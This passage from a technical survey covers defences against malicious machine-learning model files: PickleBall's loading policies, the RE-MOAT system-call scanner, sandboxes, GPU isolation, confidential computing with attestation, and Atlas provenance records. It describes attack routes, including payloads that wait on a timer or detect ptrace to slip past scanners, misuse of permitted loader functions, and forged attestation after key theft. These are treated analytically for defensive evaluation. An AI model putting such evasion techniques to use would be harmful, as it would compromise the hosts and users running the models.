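PickleBall checks which function a file calls but not the arguments. In the toy library, an attacker could call `read_weights` with the path of a private key instead of `weights.bin`, and the loader would allow it. That function only reads, so the key would stay on the machine. An attacker could do more with a permitted function that also wrote files or opened network connections, or with several functions that are harmless alone but do damage in combination. Kellas and colleagues compare this with return-to-libc attacks, in which an intruder who can't add code to a program misuses code already there.

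PickleBall's policies permit calls to between 61 and 64 functions, although the models in the test used at most 11. They also permit between 767 and 1,816 imports, of which the models used at most 63. Much of the surplus arises because PickleBall's analysis can't detect attributes of classes written in C, so it adds the whole weights-only list to cover PyTorch's classes. The separate list of permitted calls prevents most of the surplus imports from being called.

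Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that uses only permitted functions, but they left open whether one is possible. A year later, Qin and colleagues wrote that such attacks exist against other lists but that nobody had discovered one against PyTorch's. An attacker may also change what a permitted name refers to. Pradhan and colleagues describe an attack that works even with the weights-only loader on, once the victim has installed a package that overwrites a module on the loader's list.

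PickleBall covers only the pickle format. It doesn't examine the Python files a repository supplies as remote code, and it can't detect a backdoor in the weights. Kellas and colleagues think the method could extend to other formats whose files can trigger operations, such as TensorFlow's SavedModel, but they have not tried it. Once the model is in memory, the library's own code runs with all the user's privileges, and limiting those privileges requires a sandbox.

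### The right library at the right version

The quality of a PickleBall policy depends on the source code behind it. PickleBall treats the library as trusted, and the user must specify in advance which of its classes the file should produce. Users normally get this information from the model's page, which lists what to install and which loading function to use. Kellas and colleagues found it easy in practice to match a model to its library and class. For example, documentation clearly distinguished YOLOv5 models from those for its successor.

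However, the uploader writes the model's page, so in the malicious fork (S1) an attacker could use it to tell users to install a modified library whose model class has a `__reduce__` method that returns `os.system`. PickleBall would analyse the modified source, find that the class appears to need `os.system`, and permit it. Installing such a library is dangerous anyway, because its code runs outside PickleBall's control. Users therefore have to get the library from a source they already trust, and use the model's page only to learn the library's name.

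A policy can still work after its library changes version. When FlagEmbedding, one of the 16 libraries, received an update after the evaluation, the old and new policies shared 90% of their combined entries, and both allowed the same models to load. Larger changes to a model class usually stop the library from loading its old models, with or without PickleBall. The PyAnnote failure is an exception because that library still supports an old model through code the analysis overlooks.

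Policy generation is also not yet fully automatic. The analysis software can't parse some newer Python features and ignores type information in comments, so Kellas and colleagues edited five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each. The five include Flair, PyAnnote, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, the four libraries in which PickleBall did better than the weights-only loader. The researchers regard the need for manual edits as an engineering problem that better analysis software would solve. Until then, someone who knows the library has to prepare it before PickleBall can improve on PyTorch's default.

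Kellas and colleagues suggest that library maintainers generate a PickleBall policy with each release and distribute it with the library, so that users never have to run the analysis. The policy would then need the same protection against tampering as the library, because an attacker could remove the restriction by adding `os.system` to both of its lists. If maintainers signed the policy together with the library version it belongs to, the loader could check both before opening a model.

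## Limiting what a model may do to the host: MOAT

PickleBall restricts one file format during one stage of a model's use. A broader defence has to rely on something that all attacks on the host share. Hostile code needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start a program or contact a server, no matter how it entered the process. Each such request to the kernel is a system call.

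Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, propose comparing these calls with a list of what harmless models need. They call the design MOAT and its implementation RE-MOAT. Their motivating example is the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550, and several of them had worked on the earlier study of flaws in Keras and Skops.

### Why models are more predictable than other programs

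Security software has long compared programs with a record of their normal behaviour. The method tends to raise false alarms because programs differ so much. One text editor may legitimately use a cache folder that another never touches, so a list of normal behaviour that suits both has to be loose.

Digregorio and colleagues argue that models differ far less, because a model is mainly a variation on what its framework already offers. They also separate three phases: loading, when the framework reads the file and rebuilds the model; inference, when the model processes inputs; and training, when its weights change. Their central claim is that models run by the same framework, in the same phase, make a narrow and stable set of requests to the operating system. If so, a request outside that set is suspicious, even if nobody has seen the attack before.

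ModelShield, from Ali and Case, looks for known attack patterns instead, so it can allow actions that seem minor. In the PickleBall test set, it let through four models that only wrote files, with names such as `p0wn3d.txt`, to non-sensitive locations. A harmless PyTorch model doesn't need to create such a file while loading, so the write violates MOAT's rule.

### One system call, from interception to verdict

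MOAT has four components:

- The **action abstraction** translates system calls into actions that matter for security. One call can do different things: `clone` starts either a thread or a new process, depending on its arguments. An action also includes its target, so reading `model.pt` and reading the system's list of user accounts are different actions.
- The **boundary definition** lists the actions expected from one framework in one phase. Digregorio and colleagues call this list an execution boundary.
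- The **orchestrator** runs the model and marks where each phase begins and ends.
- The **tracer** intercepts the system calls and compares them with the list.

For PyTorch models that are loading, the list is short. In simplified form:

```
read files:          Python environment, model folder
change files:        PyTorch's temporary loading paths
use devices:         standard output, standard error
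own process state:   anything
system information:  the time
```

Suppose a user has saved an invented model, `demo.pt`, on a local disk, and its pickle data contains a payload that connects to an attacker's server. RE-MOAT would handle it as follows:

1. The orchestrator imports PyTorch, finishes setup work such as checking for a GPU, and sends its own process a signal. The tracer detects the signal and starts monitoring.
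2. The orchestrator calls `torch.load`. PyTorch reads `demo.pt`, which the list permits because the file is in the model folder.
3. The payload runs and asks for a network socket. Linux pauses the process as the `socket` call begins and passes control to the tracer.
4. The tracer looks up the call in the action abstraction and classifies it as network access.
5. The list has no entry for network access, so the tracer logs a violation, along with the call and its arguments.
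6. The process resumes. The payload's next call, `connect`, causes a second violation, and the connection goes through.
7. When `torch.load` returns, the orchestrator sends another signal and the tracer stops.

RE-MOAT reports the model as suspicious without any prior information about the payload or the server's address. But by then the attacker has already received the connection, because RE-MOAT logs violations and doesn't block them. It is a scanner, so users should run it in an isolated environment that contains no sensitive data.

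### Twenty-seven entries checked by hand

To find out what harmless models do, Digregorio and colleagues generated 600 of them, 100 of each of six kinds: self-contained PyTorch models, PyTorch weights for custom classes, weights for the image library Torchvision, Keras models in the current file format, Keras models in the older format, and TensorFlow models. They added about 1,000 models from Hugging Face to reach parts of the frameworks that the generated models might not use. They then ran all the models under RE-MOAT and recorded their actions.

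An analyst checked each new action before it was added to a list, assuming that the model was hostile and asking whether it could abuse the permission. If it could, the entry had to be narrowed, for example to individual files instead of a whole folder. The analyst also checked whether the action belonged in that phase. Libraries often postpone part of their setup until first use, so the researchers moved that setup into the orchestrator's preparation, before monitoring begins.

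The result is five separate lists, for PyTorch loading, PyTorch inference, Keras loading, Keras inference and TensorFlow inference. Each has between 4 and 21 entries, but many entries appear on several lists, so only 27 are distinct. The orchestrator also needs about 20 setup steps. None of the lists covers training, so the claim is untested there.

Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst needs between 10 minutes and 3 hours to check an unfamiliar action. They think someone with at least three years of experience in machine learning and systems security could add a new framework in one or two working days. Two days for 20 entries is less than an hour each, so most checks would have to be quick or many entries would have to carry over from other frameworks. These are the system designers' own estimates, and other analysts may be slower.

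The lists did not need frequent changes. The same entries worked for PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1 and for Keras 3.8 and 3.12. Installing ten more libraries for one test required extending the setup steps but not the lists.

### The harmless socket

Harmless models sometimes open a socket while loading, which seems to contradict the central claim. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes one that bound a socket to the machine's own address. The older scanner ModelTracer flagged this model because it treats any `socket` call as a sign of attack.

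Digregorio and colleagues traced a similar call in another model to a supporting library. Loading the model made Python import `huggingface_hub`, and one of that library's dependencies opened a socket to test the network. RE-MOAT avoids this false alarm by importing the library before monitoring starts. The set of requests is therefore narrow partly because of this preparation, and anyone who uses the lists with other libraries has to repeat it.

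Nambiar and colleagues also found that the frequency of system calls differs between models for different tasks, and that recordings vary with the software environment and hardware. These findings are compatible with MOAT's claim because MOAT checks which actions occur and ignores how often they occur, but they would be a problem for a list based on counts.

Their own detector, DynaHug, does use counts. It learns normal behaviour from popular models for one task, which avoids the manual checking. The text-generation version wrongly flagged 1 of 2,025 harmless files and missed 14 of 2,025 malicious ones. The researchers had made nearly all the malicious files by inserting payloads into harmless models. But when Ali and Case applied this version to PickleBall's test set, which covers many tasks, it flagged all 336 files. DynaHug wasn't designed for that use, but the result suggests that MOAT's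 hand-checked lists transfer more easily to new kinds of model.

### Thirty-one attacks with four aims

To imitate unseen attacks, Digregorio and colleagues ran RE-MOAT with framework versions that still had known vulnerabilities, or with the relevant protections turned off. They didn't adjust the lists to the attacks. The test used 31 proofs of concept: 23 built on eight published vulnerabilities, 4 from earlier research on TensorFlow, and 4 that exploited a then-undisclosed weakness in Keras.

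RE-MOAT detected all 31 attacks, but they had only four aims among them: planting a Python file that replaces a common library, sending a private file to a server, revealing the victim's IP address, and opening remote access to the machine. The test is good evidence that detection doesn't depend on how the code gets in, but weaker evidence about attacks with subtler effects on the host.

The researchers found the undisclosed weakness while building the lists. A harmless Keras model with a layer called TFSMLayer was reading an external model from the disk, which Keras's safe mode did not check. The Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it. An automatically learned profile might have included this behaviour as normal, which is another reason to check the entries by hand.

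### How the labels produce a perfect score

In the 334-model comparison, RE-MOAT flagged no harmless models and missed no malicious ones. That result depends on which models count as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues took the models from PickleBall's test set, removed three that attack only Windows, and relabelled another, which contains no payload, as harmless. This left 80 malicious models and 254 harmless ones.

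They then relabelled another 21 as harmless because these models do nothing to the host. Eighteen only print a message or do something similar. One fails with a syntax error, another prepares malicious code without running it, and the last tries to run a script that isn't in the test set. The table shows the results with and without this second change.

| Tool | Harmless flagged, new labels (of 275) | Malicious missed, new labels (of 59) | Harmless flagged, earlier labels (of 254) | Malicious missed, earlier labels (of 80) |
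|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 17 | 1 | 38 |
| Weights-only loader | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Fickling | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

With the earlier labels, RE-MOAT misses 26% of the malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues report both results and explain that they inspected the files before running the comparison. Their new labels are reasonable for a system meant to detect harm to the host. But a file that makes Python print "hello" on loading also shows that its uploader can run code on the host, and many organisations would want to refuse it. The new labels count that refusal as a false alarm, so the other tools' totals increase. PickleBall's false alarms, for example, rise from 52 to 73.

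Even with the earlier labels, RE-MOAT raised no false alarms. This is its clearest advantage over PickleBall and the weights-only loader.

### The scan of 77,974 files

For the largest test, Digregorio and colleagues collected 88,789 model files of up to 16 GiB each from PyTorch and Keras repositories on Hugging Face last updated in 2025. They excluded 10,815 files, about 12%, because these needed software that the test environment lacked. RE-MOAT loaded the remaining 77,974 and flagged 23. The researchers inspected these and found that all 23 were malicious, with payloads that ranged from running system commands to giving an attacker a remote command line.

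This is strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here, that upper limit is about one false alarm in 26,000 harmless files. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because many files on the hub are near-copies of one another and the excluded files may behave less predictably.

The number of malicious models RE-MOAT missed in the scan is unknown, because nobody checked the files it passed. Ali and Case did such a check for ModelShield. They ran four file scanners on 10,000 models and inspected the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield caught five of them. Two of the three it missed crashed the framework before the payload ran, which would defeat RE-MOAT too. The third only read a sensitive file, which a list like MOAT's would probably have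 caught.

The scan also covered only loading. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, 19 acted during inference. If the files in the MOAT study were similar, the scan would have missed a substantial share of the attacks. RE-MOAT can monitor inference and detected the proofs of concept that attack during that phase, but its false-alarm rate during inference is unknown for real uploads at this scale.

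### Repositories with remote code

Digregorio and colleagues don't discuss repositories that supply their own Python code. They selected files by extension, such as `.bin` or `.keras`, and opened them with the framework's own loading function. Unlike Transformers, that function doesn't follow `auto_map` to a repository's Python files. Some models that depend on such files would have failed without them and been among the 10,815 exclusions.

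The results therefore provide little evidence about the roughly 45,000 repositories that Siddiq and colleagues counted. RE-MOAT could monitor remote code in the same way, since that code also needs system calls to affect the host. It is less certain that harmless remote code is equally predictable, because developers can write whatever they like, and Siddiq and colleagues found thousands of places where remote code downloads more files. A list that permitted those downloads would also permit the connection in the `demo.pt` example, unless it specified which servers the model may contact.

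### What a clean run leaves open

Like ModelShield, RE-MOAT can miss a payload that stays inactive during the scan. Ali and Case list payloads that wait for a particular input, a feature of the environment or a timer. RE-MOAT's list of permitted calls for PyTorch loading includes calls that read the time, so a payload could pass the scan by checking the date and doing nothing until next month.

A payload could also detect the scanner, because RE-MOAT uses `ptrace`, the Linux feature behind most debuggers, and a program can tell when it is being traced. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that RE-MOAT resists payloads that check for this, and they know of no model files that do. But the fake privacy filter showed that attackers already have code for such checks, so it could appear in model files if scanners like RE-MOAT became common.

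Missing software can also keep a payload from running. ModelShield detected five more malicious models in PickleBall's test set after Ali and Case installed the packages those models needed. A user whose machine already had those packages would have been exposed. RE-MOAT excludes such files rather than passing them as clean, so they receive no verdict.

### From logging to blocking

If the check continued while users ran the model, it would still cover a payload that waited a month to act. Digregorio and colleagues see this as a possible use of MOAT but have tested it only as a scanner. `ptrace` would probably be too slow for a busy server, because it stops the process at every system call to switch to another program and back.

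On a laptop, with the frameworks using only the CPU, preparation took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds and tracing added at most about 3.2 seconds. The delay during loading grows with the size of the model, because larger files need more read calls. The delay during inference depends little on size, since multiplying matrices requires no system calls. The researchers did not measure these delays on GPUs, which most large models need. A GPU server would probably also need new list entries, because the framework has to communicate with the GPU's driver and the PyTorch loading list permits no device except standard output and standard error.

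A tool that blocks system calls must decide on each call before the kernel carries it out. Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) point out in *SysComb* that some monitoring tools send events to a separate program for a decision, and the dangerous action has already happened by then. Seccomp, Linux's built-in filter for system calls, acts in time, but once a process has set its filter, it can only tighten it.

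Tightening suits an ordinary web server, which needs more permissions to start up than to answer requests. *SYSPART* (2023) finds the point where startup ends and installs a stricter filter there. Models don't always fit this pattern. In MOAT's lists, a Keras model is allowed to change its memory protections during inference but not during loading. With seccomp, the administrator would have to permit this from the start.

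*Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) solves this with a filter that can switch between two sets of rules. The application makes a dummy system call when it changes phase. On six server applications, the filter reduced the attack surface during startup by 34% to 55%. But the method needs a modified kernel, and Rossi and colleagues report that Linux's developers did not adopt the change.

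SysComb works on an unmodified kernel, from version 6.6. It uses eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, verified programs inside the kernel. When a thread reaches a chosen point in the application, these programs switch it to another set of permitted calls. They can also refuse a forbidden call or kill the thread. They check each switch against a recorded map of normal transitions, so that an attacker can't jump to a phase with more permissions. Rossi and colleagues measured a slowdown similar to seccomp's.

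SysComb would need two additions to enforce MOAT's lists. First, it recognises phases from points in compiled programs, but `torch.load` is a Python function, so someone would have to find a compiled function that marks when `torch.load` runs. Second, SysComb's rules limit which system calls a thread may make, but many of MOAT's entries depend on which file a call opens. An administrator could enforce those entries with Linux Security Modules, a set of checkpoints in the kernel where a program can approve or refuse access to a particular file.

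False alarms would also be more disruptive in a blocking system than in a scanner, where somebody only has to inspect a file. A framework update that adds one harmless request could stop every model that uses the framework. Operators would have to test each update in logging mode and extend the lists before turning blocking back on.

A model server adds a difficulty because it needs the network itself. If it loads one model while answering requests for another, a network call could come from the server or from a payload. RE-MOAT doesn't distinguish between the two, which isn't necessary when the process only runs one model. ModelShield labels each model operation and passes the label to any threads and processes the operation starts, since frameworks reuse the same threads for unrelated tasks. A simpler solution would be to load each model in a separate process that never needs the network,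 and have an isolation layer around it refuse every connection.

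## Sandboxes and trusted hardware for model servers

An isolation layer that refuses every connection protects the host from the model. Some owners also want to protect the model from the host, because a machine's administrator can normally read everything in its memory, including a model's weights and its users' prompts. A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps its memory encrypted and hidden from the operating system outside it. It can also prove to a remote party which software it started with.

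Suppose a company runs the malicious `demo.pt` on a rented server, and the payload tries to send users' prompts to an attacker. A sandbox without network access blocks the transfer. A TEE does not, because the payload runs inside the protected memory with the prompts, where the host's security software can't inspect it. If the model is harmless but one of the cloud company's administrators tries to copy the weights, only the TEE helps, because the administrator controls the sandbox.

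A sandbox depends on a trustworthy host. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential containers instead treats the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the cloud provider as part of the threat. It still relies on the platform's operator for availability and correct scheduling, so an operator can refuse to run a model but should not be able to read it.

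Most trusted execution environments (TEEs) for model servers are complete virtual machines, so they also make it harder for the software inside to attack the host. But these confidential virtual machines don't separate a model from the prompts and keys in the same machine, and they don't block network access unless someone configures them to.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A container shares the host's kernel and makes system calls to it, so a kernel bug can let a payload escape. A seccomp filter reduces the number of system calls a payload can use.

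Spolti reports that in KServe 0.18, the default template for language-model services enforces Kubernetes' "restricted" profile, which forbids running as the administrator, removes special privileges and prevents a process from gaining new ones. The profile doesn't limit outgoing connections. A payload in such a pod could still read the server's files and, unless the cluster also has a network policy, contact an attacker.

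gVisor puts a second kernel, an ordinary program named Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry handles the container's system calls itself and needs only a limited set of host calls to do so. An attacker would have to find a flaw in Sentry and then another way through the restrictions around it.

Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel instead of in ordinary containers. A payload that takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the hypervisor or one of its virtual devices, which usually offer less to attack than a full Linux kernel.

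| Isolation | Host software the model can still attack | Route to the GPU | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a system-call filter | The host kernel, through permitted calls | The host's driver, directly | A very small delay per system call |
| gVisor | Sentry, and the host calls it needs | The host's driver, through a proxy | Slower file reads and new connections |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and its virtual devices | A driver inside the virtual machine | Time and memory for another kernel |

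*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives approximate figures for gVisor's overhead in a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. The agents sent prompts to models on Amazon's cloud service and waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply, so the connection delay added at most 1%.

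These figures are weak evidence about a server that runs a model on its own GPU. The agents did no GPU work and seldom read files while a user waited, whereas loading a model consists largely of reading files. If the same overhead applied, weights that normally take a minute to read would take between 72 and 84 seconds. The real figure could be lower, because much of gVisor's overhead comes from handling each system call, and a loader can read a large piece of the file in one call. gVisor should reduce throughput less than it slows loading, because a server reads little from disk once the weights are in GPU memory.

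A small virtual machine has to boot before the model can load. When it has direct access to a GPU, the hypervisor must also reserve all of the guest's memory in advance, which takes longer for larger virtual machines. As with signature checks, these delays matter mainly for small models. After startup, the guest communicates with the GPU almost directly, so generation should run at close to its normal speed.

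Whichever isolation method they choose, operators must separately decide which data and servers the model may use. Maiti's audit of the agents found 12 passwords and access keys for outside services in one agent's startup file, where any payload could have collected them. His design adds a companion container, which holds the credentials and makes authenticated requests for the agent, and a network policy that allows each agent to contact only listed destinations.

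A model server needs even less access than these agents do. Once the storage initializer has downloaded the files, the server no longer needs the credentials for the bucket. In many deployments it only has to answer incoming requests, so an administrator can block all outgoing connections. This also avoids a problem Maiti describes, where the list of permitted destinations goes out of date because large websites change their network addresses.

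### A large driver shared with the host

Giving a sandboxed process access to a GPU weakens the sandbox. A program controls an NVIDIA GPU through a large driver, part of which runs in the kernel with full privileges. A process in an ordinary container sends commands to the host's driver through device files, so a flaw in the driver can give the process control of the host.

Most of these commands use one system call, `ioctl`, with a number for the operation and a pointer to a block of data. Seccomp can check the number, but it can't read the data the pointer refers to. So an administrator who permits the commands PyTorch needs also exposes the driver code that interprets them.

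gVisor has the same difficulty in a milder form. Sentry doesn't contain a GPU driver of its own, so it forwards a selected set of commands to the host's driver. This removes the rarely used commands from an attacker's reach, but a flaw in a common one stays exposed. Operators of either kind of sandbox have to install driver updates promptly.

The container toolkit, which makes the GPU's device files and driver libraries available inside a container, is another risk. It runs with high privileges on the host while it prepares a container that may be untrusted. In recent years, researchers have found several flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit that let a malicious container access the host's files or run code on the host, and NVIDIA has released fixes.

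An operator can give a small virtual machine the whole GPU, which is called passthrough. The GPU driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a payload that exploits the driver gains control of the guest, not the host. The hypervisor and the machine's hardware must still stop the GPU from reading memory outside the guest.

Passthrough makes GPUs harder to share. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe the first general release of its design for confidential containers, which combines Kata, passthrough and TEEs from AMD or Intel. Every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode. A virtual machine that needs more than one GPU must be given all of them, so a model that needs two would occupy all eight on an eight-GPU host.

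The GPU also needs its own protection, because a CPU's TEE doesn't automatically cover memory on another device. A paper on confidential inference from Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs distinguishes accelerators with native TEE support from designs that connect an accelerator to a protected environment on the CPU. NVIDIA's release relies on native support. On its H100 and H200 GPUs, the CPU has to encrypt data before sending it to the GPU. Confidential mode should therefore slow model loading more than generation for a large model, because generation moves far less data between the CPU and GPU.

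### From measuring the software to releasing the key

A publisher that wants to keep its weights secret can encrypt them before distribution, but the server needs the key to use them. With remote attestation, the publisher's key service can check the server before it sends the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the process for a model on Kubernetes. With some of its stages combined, it runs as follows:

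1. **Prepare.** The publisher signs the container image for the server, encrypts the model and decides which conditions a machine must meet to get the key. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform's operator register reference values, the measurements they expect from approved software and hardware.
2. **Measure.** Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable node, where Kata starts a confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the software that the machine starts with.
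3. **Sign.** An agent inside the virtual machine obtains a fresh random number, called a nonce, from the verifier. It then collects signed evidence about the CPU, GPU, guest software, server image and runtime policy.
4. **Check.** An attestation service verifies the signatures and compares the evidence with the reference values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and evidence that contains an old nonce.
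5. **Release.** The key broker sends the model's key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine. The server decrypts the model in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The measurement works like a chain of digests. The hardware keeps a register R that software can extend but not set to a value of its choice. Before a component c starts, the system updates the register:

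R ← H(R ‖ H(c))

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing a component, adding one or reordering them changes the final value. The processor signs that value with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer, so a verifier can tell genuine hardware from a program that imitates it.

Trustee, the open-source project that supplies the attestation service and key broker for Confidential Containers, can release model keys. According to Red Hat (2026), it can also deliver credentials and secret configuration settings. A server could then receive its passwords only after passing attestation, so they need not be stored in an image or startup file.

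The check is only as reliable as the reference values. NVIDIA's flow lets the platform's operator help register these values, although the operator is one of the parties that must not see the weights. An operator that could register a modified guest on its own could obtain the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the model's publisher, the key broker and the attestation service among the parties that receive the values, so the publisher can review them and compare them with the policy versions in the broker's logs.

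NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* explains that the server can fetch the encrypted weight files or read them from a mounted volume, and that the weights stay secret even if neither the storage nor the network is trustworthy. A node could keep an encrypted copy to avoid another download, but the server would still have to decrypt it at every start.

### KServe's encrypted models

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that KServe has merged support for confidential serving. The storage initializer recognises models in the standard JSON Web Encryption (JWE) format and decrypts them inside a TEE. It does this for models from buckets and hubs, the same sources the proposed signature check would cover.

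Kliukovkin distinguishes encryption, which controls who can read a model, from an integrity check, which establishes whether it is the model the operator approved. JWE detects changes to an encrypted file, so an attacker who controls the bucket can't alter a few bytes unnoticed. The attacker might still be able to replace the whole file if the publisher encrypted it with a public key, which JWE permits, because anyone who has that key can encrypt a different model that decrypts correctly.

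If the initializer detects encryption automatically and accepts both encrypted and unencrypted files at the same address, an attacker could also replace the encrypted model with an unencrypted one. To prevent this, an operator would need a rule that refuses unencrypted files, or the signature check that KServe has not yet adopted.

Other groups are combining the same components. A talk listed by CC Summit (2026) described a design that uses Confidential Containers and KServe with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Weights stay encrypted until they reach a CPU TEE from Intel or AMD, and an NVIDIA H100 or B200 protects them in GPU memory. The speakers themselves call the design production-ready.

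### Adding a model digest and a sandbox policy

As NVIDIA describes it, attestation identifies the server image and the software around it. A remote party may also want to know which model the server loaded and what the sandbox allows the server to do. The signed evidence from Intel's and AMD's TEEs includes a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill. The field is too small for a policy file but can hold a digest of this information.

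Suppose the operator of `demo-model` wants to prove that the approved files run without outside network access. Trusted software in the virtual machine could collect these values, all invented:

```
nonce:            9d41...
server key:       5e08...
model digest:     e4c2...
sandbox policy:   77ad...
```

The software would compute

D = H(n ‖ k ‖ m ‖ p)

from the nonce n, the server's public key k, the model's root digest m and the digest p of the sandbox policy, and put D in the field before the processor signs the evidence. The verifier receives the four values separately, recomputes D and compares. If somebody substitutes a policy that permits network access, p changes and the comparison fails. Including k lets the verifier encrypt its reply, or a user's prompt, so that only this server can read it.

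If the model is encrypted, the software can't compute the digest of the decrypted files before attestation, because the broker releases the key only afterward. One solution is to put the expected digest in the first evidence. Once the software has the key, it decrypts the files, compares their digest with the expected one, and lets the loader open them only if the digests match. It could then produce new evidence for users who want proof that the comparison succeeded.

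D proves only that the software in the virtual machine reported these values. To rely on them, the verifier must also recognise that software from its measurement and know that it checks the model and applies the policy before starting the server. Otherwise, a modified guest could report the digest of a strict policy but enforce no policy.

The runtime policy in NVIDIA's evidence governs the interface between the guest and the untrusted host, for example whether the host may start an extra program inside the guest. A list of what the model itself may do, such as one derived from MOAT's boundaries, would have to be added.

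*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard, defines a signed deployment attestation that contains the digest of the weights, hardware evidence and a public key. The server signs each answer with the matching private key. A user could follow the signatures from an answer back to the weights, and from there to a signed summary of the training data.

Sharif's format has no field for a sandbox policy, and its model digest covers the weights but not the configuration, the tokenizer or any code. The format also puts the hardware evidence beside the digest and the key but doesn't require the evidence to include either. Anyone who can get the record signed could therefore pair genuine evidence from one machine with the digest of another model. A combined value such as D would tie them together. The proposal is an individual draft from one company, not an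 adopted standard, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

### Intel's design for hashing inside the trusted boundary

Hashing the model on the CPU leaves a gap between check and use while the data travels to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes closing this gap by verifying the model on the GPU that runs it, as Sentry does, and placing that GPU inside the same trusted boundary as the CPU. On the CPU side, a virtual machine protected by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) would form the boundary, and an extension called TDX Connect would add a secure channel to the GPU.

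| Part of the design | Status in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs | Built |
| A PyTorch loader and a link to Atlas, a system for recording a model's history | Built |
| Hardware attestation that covers the GPU's check | Waiting for TDX Connect |
| Protection of the check itself against tampering | Waiting for TDX Connect |

Spoczynski and Melara's speed claims need more support. They write that verifying a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, but in discussing scaling they describe trends without giving times for particular models. They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. By their own figure, the connection between CPU and GPU carries 32 GB per second, so sending one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds, and the claim could hold only for data already in GPU memory. A 100 GB model would take at least three seconds to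 transfer, so "seconds" is plausible if storage can supply the data that fast.

The loader printed in the paper can still load a model it hasn't verified. It reads the model file, sends the contents to the GPU for hashing and records that verification succeeded, without comparing the digest with an expected value. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. It then calls `torch.load`, which reads the file again from disk into the CPU's memory. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads, and PyTorch would load bytes that the GPU never hashed.

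Elsewhere the paper describes an algorithm that compares the final digest with an expected one, so the missing comparison is a fault only in the printed example. The second read is harder to excuse, because the design's main purpose is to check and use the same bytes. A loader that passed the hashed data straight to the model after finishing the check would fix this.

### Atlas: attesting how a model came about

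Attestation can also cover the steps that produced a model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system that runs data preparation, training and evaluation inside TEEs and signs a record of each step. The system is meant for companies that rent computing services and can't watch the work themselves.

Atlas computes digests of all of a step's inputs and outputs. When the step ends, Atlas signs those digests and measurements of the hardware and software, using a key generated in the TEE. The signed record also includes a digest of each input's own record, so a verifier can start with a finished model and trace it back to the original data, checking that the approved software ran at each step and that nobody exchanged the files between steps.

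The records go into a public log built on Sigstore's. The prototype uses TDX and works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a second model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%, mainly from writing records. Caching earlier results reduced verification time by up to half.

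The Atlas paper also cites work by Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's TEEs with less than 10% overhead. Those TEEs protect work on the CPU. Atlas protects data moving between the CPU and GPU, but attesting the GPU itself remained difficult, and the paper leaves fuller coverage to newer hardware. The overheads are encouraging for small models, but they don't measure the overhead of attested training for a current large model on many GPUs.

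Atlas could help users who can't reproduce a quantized file. If the company that made the file ran the conversion in a TEE, its Atlas record could link the digests of the original weights, the conversion software and the result. The user would rely on the hardware's signature instead of repeating the conversion. Spoczynski and colleagues did not test this case.

A complete record, like a signature, doesn't make a model safe to load. If a publisher openly includes hostile code as an input, Atlas still produces an accurate record. The record helps an investigator find where the code entered, and a policy could reject models with unapproved inputs.

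### Physical attacks and other limits

Atlas excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Designs that use TEEs commonly make this exclusion, but research published in 2025 made it harder to accept. Academic teams placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory modules that could record or manipulate the encrypted traffic. Two of these attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the approach to DDR5 and to current TEEs from Intel and AMD.

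The memory encryption in these processors is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer who sees the same bytes again can therefore infer something about the data. TEE.fail used such patterns to recover keys that sign attestation evidence. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can falsely claim that a model is about to run in a genuine TEE. A key broker that accepts the claim would send the attacker the model's key.

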